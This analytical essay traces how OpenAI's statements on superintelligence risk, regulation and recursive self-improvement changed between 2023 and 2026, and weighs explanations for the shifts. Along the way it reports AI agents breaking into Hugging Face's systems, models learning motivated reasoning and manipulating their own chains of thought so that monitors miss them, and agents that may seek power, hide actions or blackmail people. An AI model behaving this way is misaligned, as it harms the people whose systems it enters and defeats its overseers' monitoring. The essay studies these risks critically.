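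OpenAI's rule covers only deployment. A company could obey it while training a superintelligence it didn't know how to control, and perhaps while using that system internally, depending on what counts as deployment. A system that can break out of its test environment is dangerous before release, as the Hugging Face break-in showed eight months later, though OpenAI could reply that nobody can test an alignment method on a system that doesn't exist. OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework was already stricter, because its rule for models with Critical capabilities also covers development.

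### Two schools of thought

OpenAI described two schools of thought about AI. In the first, AI is "normal technology" that will spread as the printing press and the internet did, giving society a chance to adapt. Conventional policy should work, with governments promoting innovation, protecting the privacy of people's conversations with AI, and helping defend against misuse. In the second, superintelligence develops and spreads faster than anything humanity has seen. OpenAI wrote that governments should still do most of the same things in this case, but would also need to be "more innovative".

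OpenAI applied the first school's view to AI at about the current level and the second's to superintelligence, treating two rival forecasts as successive stages. It could therefore ask for light rules now without denying that there would be danger later. This approach depends heavily on noticing when the first stage ends, and OpenAI didn't say how anyone would do that.

OpenAI's reasoning about the second stage is also weak. It argued that if society can't adapt to superintelligence in the normal way, "typical regulation" probably won't be able to do much either. It therefore wanted to work closely with the executive branches and safety institutes of several countries, especially on bioterrorism and self-improving AI. This has some merit, since legislatures are slow and an agency with technical staff can act faster. But if people will struggle to adapt to something after it arrives, that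 is usually a reason to make rules beforehand. In May 2023, OpenAI started from much the same premise, that the world couldn't just react to superintelligence, and concluded that the world would probably need an inspectorate.

OpenAI's global affairs team published a paper on the economic effects of superintelligence in April 2026 and described its policy ideas as "a starting point for discussion". Critics called these ideas a cover for "regulatory nihilism", according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026).

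### The 2023 proposals, two and a half years later

OpenAI had made its May 2023 proposals when its best model was GPT-4. The table compares them with the recommendations of November 2025.

| Issue | May 2023 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectorate | An international authority that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment | None. Developers would agree on shared principles, and governments' safety institutes would help coordinate |
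| Growth cap | A possible yearly limit on how fast frontier capability grows | None. Research could inform a decision about slowing down |
| Threshold | A level of capability or computing power, with no number given | No fixed level. Oversight should be "commensurate with capabilities" |
| Burden on ordinary models | No licenses or audits of the kind meant for superintelligence | Minimal extra regulation, and no "50-state patchwork" |
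| National governments | Set up a joint project, or adopt parts of the international regime early | Coordinate through executive branches and use industrial policy to build defenses |

The biggest change is that OpenAI no longer proposed an inspectorate. It instead suggested that leading developers share safety research, find ways to race each other less, and perhaps agree on standards for testing whether they can control their systems. It compared this to building codes and fire standards. Building codes work largely because a city can send an inspector and refuse to let anyone move in, but OpenAI's suggestions included no similar enforcement.

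OpenAI's exemption for ordinary models changed little while the models improved greatly. In November 2025, OpenAI wrote that AI could outperform the smartest people in some of the hardest intellectual competitions, and that it seemed more like 80% of the way to an AI researcher than 20%. OpenAI still wanted minimal extra regulation for almost all uses of AI at that level. If the exemption expands to cover each new generation of models, it may never be clear when the stricter rules should begin.

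OpenAI's main new idea was an "AI resilience ecosystem", modeled on cybersecurity. Encryption, monitoring, standards and emergency response teams together reduced the internet's risks to a level society could live with, which no single law or company had done. This is a sensible model for scams and many other kinds of misuse, but it fits loss of control less well. Society tolerates hacking partly because it expects to be able to repair the damage, and it might not be able to do so after losing control of an AI.

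OpenAI also wanted developers and governments to keep measuring AI's effects, and adults to be able to use AI on their own terms within broad limits set by society. It expected access to advanced AI to become as basic as access to electricity, clean water or food.

### A date for the automated researcher

On 28 October 2025, nine days before the post, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, announced in a livestream that OpenAI aimed to have an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* described the second as a system that could run research projects independently. OpenAI cautioned that it might be "completely wrong" about the dates, according to *Quotes on OpenAI's timelines to automated research*, a partial transcript on LessWrong. But it had also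 committed about $1.4 trillion to infrastructure.

Recursive self-improvement depends mainly on AI that can do AI research. OpenAI had therefore set a target date for a capability that, in November, it thought might require the whole field to slow down. When somebody asked about working with rival companies in the livestream, Altman had similarly said he could imagine the whole world wanting to "carefully study this together" before a phase of recursive self-improvement began.

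The warning and the goals don't strictly contradict each other. OpenAI could build an automated researcher to work on alignment, as the Superalignment team had planned, and a company can aim for a date and still agree to wait. But in July 2023, OpenAI had set a four-year deadline for solving alignment. In October 2025, it set a date for automating AI research but none for solving alignment, which Pachocki said was "definitely not solved yet". Managers can more easily see when they are falling behind on a goal with a date, so OpenAI was likely to feel more pressure to automate research than to solve alignment.

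The same tension appeared when OpenAI started a blog for its alignment research. *Hello World* described the work as learning how to safely develop and deploy increasingly capable AI, in particular AI "capable of recursive self-improvement". In a discussion of *Announcing OpenAI's Alignment Research Blog*, someone replying on OpenAI's behalf quoted the November warning and conceded that the first blog post should have mentioned it, and OpenAI then added a link. Meanwhile, in a job advertisement titled *Research Engineer / Research Scientist / AI Systems Engineer, RSI*, OpenAI invited people to join a Recursive Self-Improvement team and build systems that would "accelerate and ultimately conduct" the company's research.

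On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had met the first goal on time. It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI also said it was making strong progress towards the March 2028 goal.

By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day its researchers worked. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described this as more than three days of "research output", but OpenAI had measured how long the agents ran, not how much they achieved. In the previous six months, a person had needed to step in at least once in more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. High-level planning was still a tiny part of what the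 agents did.

In the same post, OpenAI admitted that it did not know "how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI", though it kept the date. It wrote that automated research could help solve alignment and build defenses, but that this did not necessarily mean it should pursue *rapid* self-improvement. That would depend on keeping human control and on informed democratic choices. This admission is clearer than the November warning because it is about the company's own plan.

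OpenAI also published figures on how its use of computing power changed after it restricted a potentially dangerous model. On 7 August it found early signs that its new Astra model might have Critical hacking abilities, and required staff to run the model in more secure environments. Over the next week, the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but the amount for other models rose by 17%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. By these figures, the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI reasonably concluded that any discussion of slowing AI down has to cover where the spare computing power goes.

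### "An Alien Mind"

The same day, Pachocki (2026) published *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's most detailed public account of why alignment might fail. He called AI alien because developers grow it more than they design it. They repeat a simple adjustment an enormous number of times, producing a system nobody fully understands. Large training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people who run them. Pachocki concluded that nobody can assume such a system will follow human principles by default, or apply them to new situations as a person would.

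He divided alignment into two parts. Goal alignment is whether an AI tries to achieve the goal it has been given, which includes following instructions and working out what people mean by them. Value alignment is whether it holds to broader principles and acts reasonably when its instructions are unclear, conflict or run out. For example, if a manager asks an agent to cut a company's computing bill, a goal-aligned agent really tries to cut it. Its value alignment shows in whether it deletes records another department needs when that is the cheapest option and nobody has told it not to.

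Pachocki acknowledged that the boundary is blurry, because anyone who cares about a person's goal has to think about the values behind it. He thought value alignment was more important in the long run. In the October livestream, he had explained that as AI systems work for longer on problems at or beyond the limits of human ability, it becomes hard to fully specify what they should do.

For Pachocki, the fundamental challenge was generalization, which Leike and Sutskever had left to a footnote in 2023. He expected it to get harder as smarter systems met situations less and less like their training. He described the two main kinds of alignment training and how each can fail:

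- **Rewarding good behavior.** During reinforcement learning, developers have a model's actions graded, usually by another AI, against a set of written principles. This can work very well on average, but it depends on how many situations the training covered. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents kept to a rule against manipulating people, but they broke into computers anyway, against the spirit of values they had learned in other settings.
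- **Drawing on what the model has read.** Developers can use specially written data to bring out the decent characters a model has absorbed from human writing. But if they then train it hard enough to achieve very difficult objectives, it can learn motivated reasoning. Its thoughts still sound aligned, but it bends them to justify whatever achieves the goal. Pachocki thought another company's model had probably done this in recent security incidents.

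OpenAI was using both, and he reported that GPT-6 Astra was significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. He wasn't confident that progress on alignment would stay ahead of progress in intelligence.

There is no satisfactory theory of how AI systems generalize, so developers have to check the systems' behavior by experiment. Pachocki thought the ability to check was arguably even more important than the alignment methods. OpenAI's main bet was to monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts or answers. If developers reward only the results and never the reasoning, the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in its reasoning. Leike had kept his team's checks separate from training for a similar reason. OpenAI hid the reasoning of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, from users, mainly to avoid pressure to make it more presentable, but also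 to stop others from training their own models on it.

In October 2025, Pachocki called this method promising but "somewhat fragile". Eleven months later he wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on it was "progressively diminishing", for three reasons. Models now mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AIs, and developers have to supervise much of that. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. And they can do much more without writing any reasoning, so a monitor that reads their reasoning has less to find.

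Pachocki thought researchers might overcome these problems, for example by also training monitors to read the activity inside a model's network. Until they do, his two main points are more worrying together, because developers need good monitoring to notice when alignment methods fail in unfamiliar situations, and monitoring was getting less reliable as situations became less familiar.

### The case for continuing, and for slowing down

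Pachocki saw defense as the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. AI was becoming superhuman at breaking into computers, and he expected some agents to pursue objectives of their own and to get people to cooperate by "bargaining with, tricking or blackmailing them". People would need powerful, aligned AI to secure infrastructure, stop rogue agents in real time and invent new protections.

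Kahn called this argument circular because its answer to powerful AI was more powerful AI. It isn't strictly circular, since other developers' systems also pose a danger that OpenAI can't remove by stopping alone. But two of its premises are weak. It assumes that other developers will keep going, which a coordinated slowdown would be meant to change. It also assumes that the defensive AI will be aligned, and Pachocki had just explained why nobody could be sure of that. He warned against letting defense become "an excuse for recklessness".

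He also gave a competitive reason for directing OpenAI's research towards recursive self-improvement, which he believed was the only way to stay at the frontier. He stressed that he didn't mean the research community as a whole should greatly accelerate. Many competitors would like everyone to slow down, but would rather keep going than slow down alone. This helps explain the tension between OpenAI's warnings and its goals. It also means the company's warnings, however sincere, won't change the outcome much unless somebody changes the incentives.

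Pachocki wanted to use automated research to improve alignment and monitoring, and also to coordinate on slowing down when these fell behind. He believed no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until shared safety standards were in place. He then wanted policies such as the Preparedness Framework to become "widely mandated safety bars for continued development", enforced by auditors, government agencies or international bodies.

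The phrase "continued development" closes the gap in the November 2025 rule, because it would apply to a superintelligence in training as well as one on sale. The mention of international enforcement also revives something like the inspectorate proposed in May 2023. Pachocki was asking for more than his own company was, since its plan for global standards that same month ruled out licenses and approval requirements.

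### A warning from a new board member

Three days after Pachocki's essay, Paul Christiano announced that he was joining the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. He had led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, done foundational work on RLHF, and commented on a draft of Altman's February 2023 post. He also received a seat on the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety across OpenAI, and became a non-voting observer on the company's board.

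*Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Christiano did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. If people built superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expected them to lose control of it permanently, and then "most people could die". OpenAI had not said in its November post whether people could recover from the catastrophe it described, but Christiano said explicitly that they might not.

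He argued that once AI fully automated AI research, each improvement would produce more and better automated researchers, who could make further improvements. This feedback might or might not be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns and shortages of computing power. If it was, he thought the field could make more algorithmic progress in six months than in the nearly ten years since the invention of the Transformer, the design behind modern language models. He believed this progress would produce superintelligence.

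Second, developers use reinforcement learning to train agents to maximize reward. This might teach an agent to seek power, undermine human control and hide its actions, because doing so helps it get reward or something that usually accompanies reward. Christiano wrote that people had long considered this possible in theory, and that recent incidents suggested it was more than a theory. A rapid acceleration would make alignment harder and the consequences of failure worse.

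He estimated the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and stressed that these were subjective beliefs not based on a precise model. The estimates imply a risk of about 6% a year in the second and third years, if nothing goes wrong in the first.

Christiano said that joining the board was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge AI developers by behavior and results they can verify. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, one reader thought he had softened his writing even further. Another found it stark by his earlier standards and suggested that the risk may have been immediate enough to outweigh any pressure to be diplomatic.

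By November, the OpenAI board member was more worried. On a podcast, he said the risk of an AI takeover over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and that there was perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slowed down. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that he pointed to the hundreds of mathematical results OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month. He was choosing between round numbers, so the rise from 4% may be less exact than it looks. He also said he was speaking as a private citizen, not for the board.

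Christiano wanted developers to stop improving their training algorithms for now, because their security was too weak to prevent theft. He said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, with enough access to take most of their algorithmic work. If the companies later slowed down for safety, an adversary could steal their methods and race ahead. Better security would make a later slowdown more useful, even for somebody whose main fear is losing a race. He thought fixing the security would take at least several months, and possibly a year. He admitted that few people shared his view and didn't say where anyone at the two companies stood, but he thought a pause was reasonably likely if everyone there agreed on one.

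## Why did OpenAI's wording change?

By September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist and a new member of its nonprofit's board had both published warnings roughly as alarming as anything the company wrote in 2023. Anyone who explains why OpenAI's wording softened in 2024 and 2025 therefore also has to explain why some of it became more alarming again.

OpenAI stopped using the word "extinction", Altman wrote less about AI systems that act against people's intentions, and the company asked governments for much weaker rules. These changes may not all have the same cause, and each of the five explanations below implies a different pattern.

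| Explanation | What the texts should look like if it is right |
|---|---|
| Experience with deployed systems | Calmer after releases that went well, more alarmed after incidents |
| Authorship | Stark while alignment researchers were writing, milder once they had left |
| Audience and purpose | Different for different readers at the same time, similar for the same readers over the years |
| Commercial and legal pressure | Milder as OpenAI needed more money |
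| US politics | Less about safety rules and more about China from about the November 2024 election |

### Experience

OpenAI says its wording changed because it used to expect AGI to arrive in one leap, and now expects a series of steps that it can learn from. It had given a more detailed history about ten weeks before the March 2025 post, while arguing for a new corporate structure. OpenAI (2024) wrote that by 2020, to raise more capital, it needed to show that its technology could earn money before AGI arrived. So it built its first product, and in the process learned "how different real-world safety is from what we expected in the lab".

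If that's right, OpenAI had begun learning from deployment about three years before Leike and Sutskever warned of extinction. ChatGPT had also been out for seven months by then, so experience with products evidently hadn't eased their concern.

The order of events is also awkward for OpenAI, because it released a product to raise money and learned the safety lesson as a by-product. Mowshowitz similarly suspected that the safety benefits of gradual release were a coincidence, though the lesson could still be correct even if OpenAI learned it by accident.

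Altman's view of ChatGPT seems to have changed. In June 2023 he said he lost the most sleep over the idea that OpenAI had already done something really bad by launching it. By 2025 he was citing the uneventful years since then as a reason for confidence. But he also said in January 2025 that his sense of the dangers was roughly the same as before. Experience could explain why he trusted gradual release more, but not easily why he stopped writing about a danger he still believed in.

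Pachocki gave a different account of what insiders were learning. He said that in mid-2023, results from an internal research project called RLSlow convinced him that OpenAI could scale up reasoning models. He and a colleague spent that night at the office, thinking about the "sobering fact" that they would live to see machines meaningfully smarter than themselves and wondering how to alert people.

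He was recalling this three years later, so his account may be a little oversimplified. Still, it suggests that some senior researchers grew more alarmed in 2023 because of work OpenAI hadn't released, not anything its customers did. In September 2024, OpenAI released its first reasoning model and Altman published "The Intelligence Age", in which he promised "massive prosperity".

The company's explanation fits the events of 2026 much better. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and Pachocki discussed the incident in his September essay. He sounded more worried, as we would expect of someone who learns from experience. He also relied on unpublished internal results, which gave him a "strong expectation" that progress could continue at its current speed into recursive self-improvement.

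OpenAI's confidence in gradual release, by contrast, has risen after both progress and failures. In 2025, OpenAI cited years of steady progress as support for the method, and in July 2026 it cited a series of new failures as support. Finding failures is part of the method's purpose, so citing them in its favor isn't absurd, but it's hard to say what experience would have counted against the method.

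### Authors

The two people who signed OpenAI's starkest 2023 text left in May 2024. According to Nolan, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that nearly half the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of superpowerful AI had left. OpenAI's two main 2025 posts list no authors, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone who worked on the 2023 posts also worked on these.

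Altman's writing is a much better test because he stayed at OpenAI, so departures can't directly explain a change in what he wrote. He called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence in 2015, warned of "grievous harm" in February 2023, and barely mentioned misalignment in the essays he published between September 2024 and February 2025.

OpenAI's wording may have changed partly because different people were reading Altman's drafts. His reviewers in February 2023 included Nate Soares, Paul Christiano, and two members of OpenAI's board, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Toner and McCauley lost their seats after the board tried to fire Altman. In February 2025, the three people he thanked for reading "Three Observations" were all researchers at OpenAI. The change in reviewers probably explains only a little of the difference, because even in 2023 Altman's reviewers got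 him to qualify his claims but not to change his strategy.

Sutskever's record is also less consistent than the explanation requires. He signed both the May 2023 post on governance, which doesn't mention extinction, and the July post, which does. He wasn't always pessimistic, either. While he was chief scientist, he told Time that human babies offer a precedent for much smarter beings looking after the interests of a less intelligent one. "We know that it's possible," he said.

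Pachocki had the same job in 2026 and compared AI to an alien, so the worried people can't all have left OpenAI. The evidence better supports the weaker claim that researchers tend to write more plainly about the danger than people who run the company or lobby for it. Leike, Sutskever, Pachocki and Christiano all fit this pattern. Altman's 2015 post doesn't, since he was running a startup incubator when he wrote it.

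### Readers

The clearest way to test whether OpenAI adapts its message to its readers is to compare texts it wrote for different audiences at almost the same time.

In early March 2025, OpenAI told the public that the steady growth in its models' usefulness had been "an advantage for safety". About a week later, Lehane (2025), the company's vice president of global affairs, told the White House science office that the calendar time needed to improve a model "keeps decreasing". He wrote that computers used to take about 20 years to beat people at a new benchmark, then five, and now one or two.

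Both statements can be true. But the safety post didn't mention the shrinking calendar time, which is the main weakness of learning from each system in turn. Lehane presented it as good news, listing it third of three "scaling principles" in a case for growth. The first two came from Altman's "Three Observations".

OpenAI's technical policies from the same period followed a different pattern. In April 2025, with the same investors and US president as in March, the company revised its Preparedness Framework and wrote much more about misalignment than it had in 2023.

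OpenAI made a similar pair of statements in the autumn. On 27 October 2025, it told the White House science office that it was pleased with the administration's AI Action Plan and discussed how to keep America's lead in AI (OpenAI, 2025). Ten days later, it told the public that the risks of superintelligence were potentially catastrophic.

Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, reported that in September 2026 Pachocki called for an industry slowdown on the same day that OpenAI published figures on how much work its agents were doing for its researchers.

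Audience and purpose therefore explain much of the variation at any one time, but less of the change over the years. In May 2023, Altman asked the US Senate for an agency to license powerful models. In March 2025, Lehane asked another part of the federal government for a scheme that companies could join on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". Altman also published both his 2015 warning and his reassuring 2025 essays on his personal blog, although by 2025 he had far more readers, many of whom knew him as the man behind ChatGPT.

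### Money and the law

OpenAI has been frank about its need for capital. In 2019 it estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion. In December 2024 it wrote that it needed "more capital than we'd imagined" and that investors at this scale required "conventional equity", meaning ordinary shares without a cap on profits. Investors had a strong bargaining position. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reported that $6.6 billion of new funding in late 2024 would turn into debt unless OpenAI restructured. Altman published "The Intelligence Age" shortly before the company announced this funding.

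In a May 2025 letter to employees, published by OpenAI (2025), Altman wrote that serving everyone might eventually take trillions of dollars. He also gave a reason for the new structure unrelated to investors' demands, arguing that the old cap on profits had made sense when it looked as though one AGI project might dominate, but not in a world with many.

The timing of the softer essays fits a commercial explanation, but the rest of the record doesn't fit it well. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, four years before the extinction warning, so a large investor didn't prevent OpenAI from publishing one. In 2026, after the restructuring, the company published its chief scientist's call for slowdowns on its own website. If a growing need for money had made OpenAI's language steadily milder, neither of these should have happened.

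One possible clue is a sentence in the December 2024 post, where OpenAI wrote that it had learned to think of its mission as "a continuous objective rather than just building any single system", and that it had to become "an enduring company". If AGI is just one point in a long series of products, investors are buying part of a normal business rather than part of a project that might end when it succeeds in building AGI.

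The continuous view that OpenAI announced about ten weeks after publishing its restructuring plan was convenient for a company selling shares. That doesn't make it false or insincere. Altman had described a gradual transition in January 2023, nearly two years before the plan.

Legal pressure partly had the opposite effect. Under the December 2024 plan, a new kind of company would have run the business while the nonprofit worked on health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain pointed out that the plan gave the nonprofit no explicit connection to AI safety or security. In May 2025, OpenAI decided that the nonprofit would keep control, and credited talks with civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

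The attorneys general kept watching OpenAI after the final deal. California's promised to keep "a close eye" on whether the company stuck to its charitable mission, and Delaware's reminded people that her office was willing to go to court. This scrutiny gave OpenAI good reason to talk about safety *more*.

OpenAI published its November 2025 warning soon after completing the restructuring. The company may have wanted to reassure the attorneys general, felt freer to speak once the deal was done, or become more worried, and the timing fits all three explanations.

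### The missing word

Critics of the restructuring often point to OpenAI's tax returns. The nonprofit must describe its mission to the US tax authority every year, and officials can use the description to judge whether it deserves its tax exemption. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares every version.

| Tax year | Safety wording | "Unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" |
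|---|---|---|
| 2016–2020 | OpenAI wants to "help the world build safe AI technology" | Included |
| 2021 | OpenAI's own goal is to "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" | Included |
| 2022–2023 | As in 2021, and its AI "safely benefits humanity" | Included |
| 2024 | None | Removed |

OpenAI's mission statement for 2024 was the first with no reference to safety. In it, OpenAI says only that its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The statements for 2022 and 2023 used the word "safely", and all the earlier ones included the phrase "safe AI technology". Gioino was therefore wrong to write that "safely" had been in every earlier filing.

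Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, noticed the change and linked it to OpenAI's move towards profit. Gioino quoted his conclusion that the company was "making its profits a higher priority than the safety of its products".

The rest of the filing doesn't support such a strong conclusion. Altman signed OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 on 17 November 2025, eleven days after the company's warning about catastrophic risk. In the section on accomplishments, OpenAI still gave the importance of AI that "safely benefits humanity" as its reason for setting up a Safety and Security Committee. It also reported that the nonprofit's grants had nearly tripled to $7.6 million, some of it for research on AI alignment and safety. That is very little money by OpenAI's standards, but it would be odd to report it in a document meant to signal a retreat from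 safety.

OpenAI dates the short mission statement to 2019, when it planned to fulfill the mission "primarily by attempting to build safe AGI". So the company added "safely" to its tax returns about three years after adopting a public mission without the word. It wrote of the 2019 change that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal".

The filings also lagged well behind the business. On 13 November 2024, Altman signed OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023, which described the organization as unconstrained by a need for financial return. Six weeks later, OpenAI published its post about investors and conventional equity.

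OpenAI's removal of that financial phrase is better evidence of commercial pressure than its removal of "safely". The phrase had been in every mission statement since 2016, and it would have looked strange from a company with ordinary shareholders. But its removal has little to do with how OpenAI described misalignment, which none of these mission statements had mentioned.

Ebrahim's more practical worry is that if the mission doesn't explicitly mention safety, "it will be hard to hold their boards accountable for it". This is reasonable whatever OpenAI's motive was, although the company's agreements with the two attorneys general give them something else to enforce.

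### Washington

President Trump signed an order on AI three days after taking office in January 2025, and on 6 February the government asked for ideas for an AI Action Plan. OpenAI was responding to that request, and the plan was meant partly to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance", according to NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to*, the federal page that collects the replies.

Lehane answered in the same terms, opening with a line from Trump's order and describing a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". He wrote that the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model showed America's lead was narrow and shrinking. He asked for relief from 781 AI-related bills in state legislatures, arguing that state laws help China because they are easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones.

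In exchange for working with the federal government, companies would get protection from state rules on the security of frontier models. Lehane's example was SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most powerful systems. He also wanted technical standards for frontier models and mentioned the dangers of cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Taking part would be optional for companies, though.

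Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan, for an article published six days before the submission, that OpenAI's new safety post was part of "a broader push" to minimize real government oversight. He was largely right about the policy, but the submission doesn't show that the safety post was written with that aim, and in the post OpenAI had promised to support government expertise on AI safety.

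Politics best explains why OpenAI changed what it asked governments to do. A request for licenses would have had little chance under an administration that saw safety rules as obstacles. The argument about China also suited that administration, but it doesn't resolve the worry about misalignment, because a system nobody can control is dangerous whichever country builds it.

The change in tone is harder to attribute to politics because it began before the election. Altman published "The Intelligence Age" about six weeks before the vote, and Lehane later borrowed its title phrase for his submission, so OpenAI had the optimistic language before it found a political use for it. The theme of rivalry with autocracies was even older. Altman had warned about an autocratic regime with superintelligence in February 2023.

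The 2026 statements also went against the political mood. Trump was still refusing to slow AI development in September, when Pachocki wrote that international coordination on AI needed to become "a top priority for governments around the world".

### Guesses about motive

Some outside readers have focused on OpenAI's motives rather than the timing of its statements. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a frequent critic of the AI industry, told Nolan that the March 2025 post felt like "marketing" and was "a way to hype AGI". Two years earlier, other critics had called the warnings about extinction marketing. They may all have been right, but if both warnings and reassurances count as marketing, that explanation doesn't help predict which OpenAI will publish next.

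Robert Trager of Oxford made a more useful guess, that OpenAI was offering "potential future justifications" for actions that might not meet its earlier safety standards. Harlan Stewart of MIRI similarly wrote that the company had got itself into "a difficult PR corner". If they were right, OpenAI's standards should have slipped soon afterwards. The April 2025 framework is mixed evidence, because OpenAI said more about misalignment in it but tracked two kinds of autonomy less closely.

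By 2024, some people who followed OpenAI had concluded that it was making claims that couldn't all be true. On their account, it told recruits that it would build AI that could transform the world, told the public that it cared a great deal about safety, and let investors believe that safety would cost them very little. They advised everyone to ignore the messaging and watch what the company did.

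Others objected, with some justification, that this accusation included no quotations. One charge was that OpenAI denied making anything dangerous, but Altman had publicly promised to treat the risks of AGI as existential and had signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI.

In most of its shifts in wording, OpenAI seems to be expressing different parts of one consistent view, though from outside this can look the same as saying whatever suits the occasion. Lehane's message about speed is compatible with the safety post's message about steady progress, and Altman's consistent private position on the dangers is compatible with his silence about them in his essays.

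OpenAI's March 2025 claim that it "used to view" AGI as a sudden event comes closest to the second. Altman had publicly described a gradual transition two years earlier, and Brundage disputed the post's sentence about GPT-2 within days. But different people at OpenAI may have held different views, and whoever wrote the claim may have been describing their own.

OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about the post. The best evidence about any of these texts is still the draft passages and comments that Soares published in 2023, because they show which words Altman changed after which objection. Nothing similar is public for the 2025 posts and essays.
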